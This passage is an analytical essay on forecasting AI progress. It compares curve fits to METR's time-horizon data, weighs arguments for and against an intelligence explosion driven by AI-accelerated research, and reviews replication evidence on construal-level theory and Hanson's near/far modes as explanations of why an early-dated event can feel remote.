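In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's own data fitted a curve about to flatten. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The leading models of that spring and summer had horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so theirs would level off at between three and four hours.

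The S-curve fit the points much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues calculated the error from the horizon itself, which must have been in minutes, judging by the size of the figures, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon.

Whether error is measured in minutes or on a logarithmic scale determines which models affect the fit most. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 5 minutes for an early model whose actual horizon is 1 minute, and 180 minutes for a recent model whose actual horizon is 170. The error in minutes is larger for the recent model (10, compared with 4), but the error on a logarithmic scale is much larger for the early one, because its prediction is five times the actual horizon, while the recent model's is only 6% too high.

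All the models released before 2024 had horizons under ten minutes. When the error is measured in minutes, those models hardly affect the fit, and a few recent models determine the shape of the curve. If METR's exponential had missed one model by 71 minutes and matched the other 14 exactly, its mean squared error would still have been about 340.

A logarithmic scale suits this question better than a scale in minutes, because any change in the growth factor shows up as a bend. The uncertainty is also proportional to the horizon. METR's margin for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, runs from about half the estimated horizon to more than double. Fitting in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the models whose horizons are least certain in minutes.

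Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they and METR minimised different errors. They also acknowledge that they judged their curves only on the data used to fit them. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and mainly wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

They also offered a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, in which companies train a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced reasoning with o1-preview in September 2024. In this two-curve model, basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. As in Kurzweil's account of Moore's law, successive S-curves can together look like an exponential. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

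The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. Seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, which was already above the curve's ceiling. That estimate was not decisive, because its margin of error reached down to 1 hour and 50 minutes. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, even the low end of the margin was five hours.

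The second model held up longer because it predicted no flattening before the summer. METR's November update still showed an exponential, which is evidence against this model too, although the tasks had changed by then. Ge and colleagues had asked people to run this kind of test as data came in, to see which forecasts proved more accurate.

### Flattening predicted too early

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses what he calls the Wharton paper, after its authors' business school. He treats it as the worst case of a common mistake, which is to assume that growth is about to level off because it must do so eventually. He also cites the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook, which predicted year after year that solar construction would level off, though it kept growing. In his other example, the United Nations repeatedly predicted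 that the fall in birth rates would soon slow in countries where it continued at the same pace.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For anyone who can't do that, he suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If we come across a trend at a random point in its life, and it is A years old, the chance that it will continue for at least x more years is

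A/(A + x).

If a trend has lasted A years, one forecasting rule puts the chance that it will last at least another x years at A/(A + x). The chance is one half when x = A, so the median forecast is another A years. Alexander dates the rapid progress of AI from 2019 and gets about seven more years. By the same rule, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend started. If reasoning is a separate technology, as Ge and colleagues think, its trend was only about a year and a half old in early 2026, and the same rule gives a 57% chance that it ends within two years. The rule can't be used to choose between these starting dates, because that choice requires an understanding of causes, which the rule is meant to replace.

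His examples show that forecasters often predict flattening too early, but not how often, since he chose them to illustrate the mistake. He also gives a case in which growth did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines to about 3,500 km/h and has stayed there since, because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

### The end of the world population curve

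The opposite mistake is to trust a fitted curve for too long. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a forecast in the journal Science based on estimates of world population over about two thousand years. They found that the number of people, N, in year t closely followed the formula

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The 1960 paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fits world population to an almost exactly hyperbolic formula. Under that formula, the population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is the date in the title, with a margin of error of five and a half years.

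They expected such growth because people who can communicate work together against nature, so a larger population finds better ways to feed itself and grows faster still. Christiano cited the same pattern of rising growth rates against Felten.

| Start of year | Formula, in billions | Actual population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | about 27 | 7.9 |
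| 2025 | about 96 | 8.2 |

The actual population stayed above the forecast curve for more than thirty years, until the mid-1990s, and was only about a tenth below it in 2000. On 13 November 2026, the population was about 8.3 billion.

But the growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Anyone who compared growth rates could have seen by the early 1980s that the curve no longer applied, more than ten years before the population itself dropped below it.

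The formula failed because people chose smaller families as they became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception. Food supplies and medicine kept improving, and a larger population still produced more technology, but that technology no longer led to further population growth.

Lindy's law would also have predicted badly here. It gives a two-thousand-year-old trend about a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years, and this one ended in about that time. Despite its long record and good fit, the trend ended once the cause of the growth changed.

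It is also uncertain whether AI has a feedback loop strong enough for hyperbolic growth. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) put METR's time-horizon trend into a model in which AI speeds up AI research, and progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations. If the time horizon were heading for a ceiling, the earliest sign would be a lengthening doubling time, just as the earliest sign for population was a falling growth rate. As of November 2026, METR's chart showed no such lengthening.

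## Why do well-informed readers of the same evidence still disagree?

People who understand exponential growth still disagree about where it is leading. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

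In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel explained that by 13 November he expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought it might come in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because he had watched AI solve hard problems in mathematics and concluded that AI research would go the same way, not because he had discovered exponential growth.

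People can accept the same data and still disagree about what to measure, what would count as the singularity, how strongly AI speeds up its own development, and which past cases to use as a guide.

### From a 16-hour horizon to a date

Defining arrival differently can move its predicted date by decades. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double 3.4 times if arrival means a working month (167 hours), or about 7 times if it means a working year (about 2,000 hours).

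METR's two longer trends give doubling times of 131 and 196 days. The table counts from May 2026. Its last two rows add time for companies and public services to reorganise around the new systems.

| What counts as arrival | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of a working month | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Horizon of a working year | late 2028 | early 2030 |
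| Transformed economy, after 20 years of adoption | late 2048 | early 2050 |
| Transformed economy, after 40 years of adoption | late 2068 | early 2070 |

The year-long horizon is 2.5 years away with the shorter doubling time and 3.7 years away with the longer one, a difference of about 15 months. Waiting for a transformed economy could add decades. After the first power stations opened in the 1880s, electric motors took roughly forty years to drive half the machinery in American factories. AI may spread much faster, but two people who read METR's chart the same way could still give dates forty years apart.

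The doubling time matters more when the target is further off. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, METR projected that it would reach a month between late 2028 and early 2031 (Infobae, *Inteligencia artificial*, 2025). A doubling time of 131 days brings that forward to mid-2027.

People also disagree about what counts as "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI improving AI. METR (2026) found that some writers use the term whenever a model's abilities help make better models, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam distinguishes five types, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He thinks there has been real progress on the first two and expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he doubts that a runaway loop will follow unless there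 is a major conceptual breakthrough. Depending on the type meant, someone could quote him as saying that self-improvement is already here or that it is nowhere in sight.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people will stay in control of it. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and the slow work of changing how people and organisations do things. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and the flow of work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, people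 also want evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that many people can use AI without using it much. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Several economists take a similar view. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says AI is probably as big as the Industrial Revolution. He expects growth to accelerate, but to much less than many people in Silicon Valley expect, because the slowest step in a process limits the speed of the whole process. However many cancer drugs AI proposes, each will still need years of clinical trials and official approval.

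The economist Alex Imas, who now works at Google DeepMind, wrote in November 2026 that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially while the wider economy seemed almost unchanged. He thinks this is partly because a single agent, however good, doesn't transform a company. Many agents would have to work well together, and most tests of AI don't measure that.

Adoption can also be abrupt in one line of work and gradual across the economy. Smith argues on Noahpinion that a technology usually becomes worth adopting once it passes some threshold of usefulness, and that productivity in that line of work then rises fast and soon levels off. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines. A person whose trade has just crossed its threshold may feel that the singularity has come, even though national statistics have hardly changed.

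These arguments concern the wider economy, but an intelligence explosion could start within a few AI companies, which do the relevant research and adopt their own systems immediately. Someone who agrees with everything in *AI as Normal Technology* about hospitals and factories therefore needs a separate reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

A commenter on Patel's essay showed this confusion of thresholds when he objected that he used AI every day in a real job and saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely agreed about the job. He had argued for a year and a half that AI systems are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thought it naive to expect current ones to automate all office work. His forecast depended on automating AI research, which he thinks is easier.

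### Steady or explosive

The choice of measure can make the same progress look steady or explosive. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam reports Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. By that rule, when the index rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. Smith, who looks at the index, calls progress rapid but steady, though a chart of the time horizon would curve steeply upwards.

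The philosopher David Thorstad relies on a similar choice in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in several other tasks, such as weather prediction. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

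Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and said nobody had. The following year METR published a candidate, the time horizon, which measures tasks by the hours of human work they take. He could reply that hours of human work aren't units of intelligence either, and Nguyen and Fithian's finding that equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve would support him.

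Readers can also disagree because they measure automation differently. According to Naam, a graph from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely on its own. One reader could fairly call the company's research nearly automated, while another could say its automation hasn't begun.

### The case that progress feeds on itself

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This resembles Kurzweil's prediction, but it depends on a weaker assumption, that AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, rather than on his claim that technology as a whole has always accelerated.

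Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains why AI research might be the first field to speed up. Once AI can do all of that research, companies will soon be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Software can also be improved without building new factories.

This was mostly theory until METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out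 faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

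Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how a twelvefold gain in productivity could go with only a doubling in progress. Ability grows through both better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. In the simple model she uses, labour L and experimental computing C matter equally:

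pace of software progress = √(L · C)

If C stays fixed, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour. She argues that if better AI keeps multiplying the labour, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The match between ten and twelve is encouraging, but it isn't strong confirmation, because the ten comes from rounded guesses and the twelve from interviews and informal polls that METR found hard to interpret. Sceptics can also use the calculation to argue that if ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, the returns to research are already falling steeply, and a further doubling would need a far larger increase in labour.

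Other researchers can't check most of this. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. But METR might equally have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

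Patel's argument from mathematics doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. He writes that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks AI improved so fast because a computer can check the answers and let it practise thousands of times, and that AI research has the same advantages. Today's AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and can work around the clock, so he expects one automated researcher to do about 50 times as much in a week as a human researcher.

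But mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. In Cotra's model, 50 times the labour with the same number of computers would make software progress √50, or about seven, times as fast. That would still be an enormous change, and it shows how much of the disagreement depends on what experiments need.

### The case that progress gets harder

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave the classic objection to Kurzweil in a 2011 essay with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. He argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, because each discovery reveals further complications. He called this the complexity brake. Allen thought that nobody could write software with human-level intelligence without first understanding human thought, and he expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

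Kurzweil replied within days that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen thought. He argued that the genome holds the brain's design and compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so the brain must build its trillions of connections by repeating simpler patterns and learning from experience.

Both men were wrong about the route. Companies built today's systems by training large networks on text, without first having to understand the brain. Allen's brake may still apply to the new route. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that building an advanced AI system involves so much friction that adding agents and computing power brings more and more repetition and waste.

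Thorstad generalizes the argument by comparing research to fishing in a pond. People catch the easy fish first, and the ones left are deeper and warier. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. He argues that cleverer researchers don't escape this, because the problems themselves get harder.

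His example of chips is weaker than it looks. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. If AI gets harder to improve at the same rate, but each doubling in its ability adds more than 14% to the research that people and machines can do, progress will speed up even though ideas are getting harder to find. Drug research suggests that progress can get harder much faster than it did for chips, and nobody knows whether AI is more like chips or drugs.

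Thorstad's point about bottlenecks would apply even if productivity weren't falling. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast. That would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year, but any further speedup would have to come from the tenth that people still do.

Garicano and Imas apply the economic argument to AI. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI had improved faster in recent years but that each further step had required more research spending than the last. They estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

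Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared six weeks later, counts against him, although a doubled pace falls short of a runaway loop. He may have missed the change because he could see only public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at those models could argue that there was one sudden improvement with Claude Mythos and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes models Anthropic has kept for its own use.

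Naam's other evidence came from inside OpenAI. In the first seven months of 2026, its models completed, without human help, 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. A machine that has to complete weeks of such work in sequence needs to be far more reliable. A project with 20 steps, each with an 86% chance of success, would succeed about 5% of the time if the machine could not notice and repair its mistakes. Patel's side can answer that good agents do check and repair their work, and that reliability is what has been improving.

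### How strong the feedback has to be

Both sides accept that AI helps to improve AI and that improvements get harder, but they disagree about which effect is larger. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) estimates the strength of this feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links, such as the effect of better AI on research and the effect of more research on AI. A rough calculation suggested that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but was getting stronger. Naam thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger.

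His figure is easy to interpret if we picture each improvement causing another. If a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of f, then f², and so on, the total is 1/(1 − f) as long as f is below 1. A loop that is five times too weak has an f of 0.2, so feedback adds only 25% to what people achieve themselves. An f of 0.5 doubles their gains, and at an f of 1 the total has no limit.

Tadepalli's simulations, which ended in an explosion 49% of the time, show why experts can't easily settle the matter. In his model, an explosion requires AI to become able to do more of the research and to do more work with the same computers. Efficiency gains alone eventually leave people as the bottleneck, while AI that can do every task inefficiently has too few chips to run on, because their number is fixed. He found that insufficient efficiency was the more likely obstacle.

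He measures it by a return, r, the number of times research capacity doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If x is that total, leaving out duplicated work, then x grows at a rate proportional to x^r, because capacity is the speed at which x grows. This is the rule for self-improvement given at the start, with r in place of p. Each doubling of x then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last.

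Tadepalli's best estimate of r is 1.07, but his 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The table applies the rule to these values, assuming efficiency is the only limit and the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 46% longer | about 95 years |
| 1 | same length | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | about 8 years |
| 2.52 | 65% shorter | about 18 months |

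One uncertain number can make the difference between 18 months and most of a century. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never happened when the rate of efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, and happened 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Two forecasters can therefore each pick a respectable estimate and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

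The fastest row of the table is too fast to take literally, because its tenth doubling would take about 40 minutes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that models borrowed from economics make infinite growth look easier than it is, because they neglect the time each trip round the loop takes. Growth can become infinite only if that time quickly shrinks towards zero, and training and testing a model takes a while. If no doubling could take less than a month, the ten doublings would take about two years, and growth after that would be an ordinary exponential. That rules out a literal singularity, but the growth would still feel fast.

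### Which past cases to trust

When nobody can measure the feedback well, people rely on past cases, which support different conclusions, and no case is obviously the right one to use. Patel uses mathematics from 2023 to 2026, where AI went from useless to better than the experts. Thorstad uses chips, drugs and crops, and Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity.

One of the clearest disagreements between Naam and Patel is about the mathematical case. Naam accepts that AI is superhuman in some formal parts of mathematics and expects the same in other fields where machines can check answers almost perfectly, but he doesn't think most research is like that. AI research seems to be partly checkable. A computer can quickly score a model on a test, but it can't so easily determine whether the test measures anything worthwhile, and METR did not find the tests that AI designed useful.

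Readers sometimes extrapolate from a single case. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines, citing Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. One early example can't show whether the proportion would hold through many rounds of improvement. The same objection applies to extrapolating from three years of AI in mathematics, though that record covers many problems rather than one.

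In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes the widest comparison, in which a forecaster asks how often the largest and fastest change in history happens within the next few years. That forecaster will start from a very low probability, while one who asks how often a steady trend in AI continues for another two years will start from a much higher one, even though both can be describing the same event. Evidence should eventually outweigh the starting point, but this may take a long time because so much of the best evidence is redacted.

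### Agreement about direction

Williams divides the view that superintelligence is close into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, among whom he counts Narayanan. But he thinks their arguments, the best of which don't challenge the direction, show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and less powerful than the believers expect.

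This describes the argument over adoption well. Garicano expects a change as large as the industrial revolution and mainly disputes how fast it can come. It fits the argument over self-improvement less obviously, because growth keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and keeps slowing if r is below 1. But when r is close to 1, the difference takes a long time to appear. Under the table's assumptions, ten doublings take about 8 years if r is 1.07 and about 12.5 years if it is 0.93. Two people who disagree about whether r is above or below 1 could therefore see much the same growth for a decade before the evidence showed which of them was right.

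Smith similarly notes that in three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely, and that even Erdil's 20% was high enough to need a plan.

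## Why can an event feel remote even to someone who gives it an early date?

Someone can accept Erdil's 20% chance of an early intelligence explosion and still feel no urgency. A person's sense of urgency need not match the date they expect. Altman was calm about a takeoff he thought had begun, while Vinge was uneasy about an event decades away.

Psychologists measure felt distance by asking people, for instance, to rate from 1 to 7 how close or distant something next year feels. Two people who both know next year is twelve months away can give different ratings. Researchers have found several things that might change such ratings, but they tested them with chores, holidays and savings. None of the experiments were about AI, so using them to explain feelings about the singularity is arguing by analogy.

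### Abstract events and distant ones

The best-known explanation is construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. Their 2010 paper, *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, treats the future, the past, remote places, other people's viewpoints and things that might not happen as forms of a single distance, measured from the self in the here and now. According to the theory, people picture distant things abstractly, by their purpose and main features, and near things concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and well-dressed people, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

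In the founding 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. The two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology.

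In a second experiment, reported in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002) gave 84 students four scenarios, such as a camping trip, each with a list of 38 objects to sort into groups. Students who imagined the events in the coming days made 7.06 groups on average, while those who imagined them months later or the following year made 5.90. Fewer, broader groups suggest more abstract thinking. The difference was clear for three of the scenarios but not for moving house.

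The theory also says the reverse, that thinking about an event abstractly makes it feel more distant. The proposed reason is that people usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, so they come to associate missing details with distance, and keep doing so even when they know as much about a distant event as about a near one.

In *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity* (Liberman, Trope and colleagues, 2007), 48 students read that Ron was considering opening a bank account and that other people were considering similar steps. Half wrote down why the person would do it, and half wrote down how. All then estimated how long it would be until the person did it. For the bank account, the average estimate, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was about 22 hours among students who had written about how and five and a half days among those who had written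 about why. When 56 other students did the same exercise with their own goals, those who had thought about how expected to start after about 11 days, and those who had thought about why expected to start after about 25.

Thinking about why to do something might make people doubt that it is worth doing, so Liberman and colleagues ran two more experiments without the why question. In one, some students read that a person would "proofread the paper", and others read that the person would check it for spelling and typing errors. Students who read the more abstract wording, "proofread the paper", again gave later times.

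If this holds for the singularity, it should feel remote whatever date people give it. Vinge defined it by the failure of prediction, so nobody can picture its details the way a wedding guest can picture the journey there. But the students in these experiments named a time and didn't rate how far away the event felt. Abstract thinking moved the dates they named, so the results don't explain why an event would feel remote to someone who gives it an early date. The delays were also only a matter of days, and the tasks were small ones that people can do whenever they like.

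### What the replications found

The first half of the theory, that distance makes people think abstractly, has received little support from large studies. Calderon and colleagues organised 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, which tested 11,775 people on distance in time, in space, between people and in likelihood. For distance in time, they repeated the 1998 experiment with 2,941 people. Those who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow.

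Spatial distance and likelihood had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect. People described the actions of someone similar to themselves more abstractly than those of someone dissimilar, apparently because the abstract descriptions also sounded more flattering. The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how flattering the descriptions were.

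The project also asked people how distant tomorrow and next year felt, and the ratings for the two differed by 0.98 standard deviations. So next year feels much further away than tomorrow, but people hardly think about it more abstractly.

Defenders of the theory object in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. They add that the people who rated the distances had not taken part in the experiment. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their own new study both show an effect of time.

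The complaint about attention has some basis, since 21.5% of people in the time experiment gave the wrong answer when asked when the activities were supposed to happen. But excluding them did not change the estimated effect, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied by country or language.

A more careful experiment found a larger effect. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had students enter the date one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their life then. They registered their analysis in advance and excluded anyone who entered the wrong date. Students chose the abstract description for an average of 13.88 out of 25 activities when they thought about next year, and 12.60 when they thought about tomorrow. The same paper lists an unpublished 2009 study by Bar-Anan that had almost twice as many people and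 found a result in the opposite direction.

| Experiment on distance in time | People | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope, 1998 | 32 | 0.92 |
| Bar-Anan, 2009 | 897 | −0.18 |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 485 | 0.28 |
| Calderon and colleagues | 2,941 | 0.08 |

An experimenter needs about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. The median experiment in the earlier literature had 70. Experiments that small can find such an effect only by luck, and when they do, they greatly exaggerate it. If journals publish mainly the successes, the evidence will look much stronger than it is. A 2024 reanalysis corrected for this and put the average effect in earlier studies near zero.

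Other parts of the theory have fared no better. According to SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference report from a society for improving psychological research, 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies failed to replicate when they were repeated with two and a half times as many people as the originals.

A test of reaction times found an association between the future and abstract ideas. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, had people sort words by pressing keys, and they were faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns. The association was largely absent for words about the past. If distance in time alone made things abstract, words about the past should have shown the same association. The result would make more sense if people find the future abstract because they don't know what will happen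 in it.

So an event's distance in time may have a small effect on how abstractly people picture everyday actions, at least when they concentrate on the date. To make the singularity feel remote, the effect would have to run the other way, with abstract thinking making an event seem further off. The 78 laboratories did not test this, and the evidence for it comes mainly from small experiments in the same tradition. The singularity may still feel unreal because nobody can picture it, but construal-level theory now provides little support for that idea.

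### Hanson's near and far modes

The economist Robin Hanson began using the theory to criticise ideas about the future in November 2008, before most of this evidence existed. He was debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

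Hanson distinguished near mode, in which people think about themselves, the present, practical details and safe steps, from far mode, in which they think about other people, distant times, global events, broad trends and ideals. He argued that thinking about one thing in either group brings the rest of that group to mind, although they don't go together in reality. Someone who thinks about the distant future will therefore tend to picture a single worldwide event, trust theories too much and overlook practical obstacles. Hanson thought this inclined people to expect a global conflict with a united and alien enemy, and to neglect the possibility of trillions of odd but ordinary creatures living mostly in peace.

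This use of the theory makes believers in a singularity look more suspect than doubters. Far mode, as Hanson describes it, makes people confident about dramatic events, but it doesn't make them choose late dates. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applied the same idea to researchers who expected human-level AI in 50 years. He distrusted their forecasts because people are overconfident about abstract, distant things. Such overconfidence is a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions.

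Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was trying to reverse stupidity. If a bias makes people expect a future with nine particular features, it doesn't follow that the real future will lack all nine. If each feature independently had an even chance, the probability that all nine would be absent is 1 in 512, the same as the probability that all nine would be present. Correcting for the bias only means taking more seriously the futures in which at least one feature is missing. Hanson replied that people seem to keep adding matching features to a scenario however many it already has, though he admitted that the psychologists had reported no data directly on this.

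Hanson's remedy was to test abstract ideas on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, summarises his advice as avoiding new abstractions that deal only with far things. Hanson had tested one such idea himself, that tools which improve tools could lead to a runaway advantage. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers as such tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of hypertext. But the team never gained a large lead over everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why a small group of AIs should do better.

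Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools sped up only the visible part of the work. A word processor helps people type up their ideas but not come up with them. If typing takes a tenth as much of the effort as Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%, far too little to drive further gains. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve its own thinking would not have this limit. So even a familiar example didn't settle the argument, because the two men disagreed about whether it was comparable to self-improving AI. Hanson's advice is still sensible, whether or not construal-level theory is right.

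Hanson also thought that people are more idealistic in far mode. In *Near-Far Summary*, on Overcoming Bias, he credits far mode with flexibility, perspective and self-control, but calls far minds "more deluded and hypocritical". On this view, someone could sincerely tell an audience that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and take out a 30-year mortgage the same week, because the prediction is made in far mode and the mortgage decision in near mode. That would explain fairly well why an event can feel remote to someone who gives it an early date, but it is speculation in Hanson's style, not an experimental result.

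### How long the years feel

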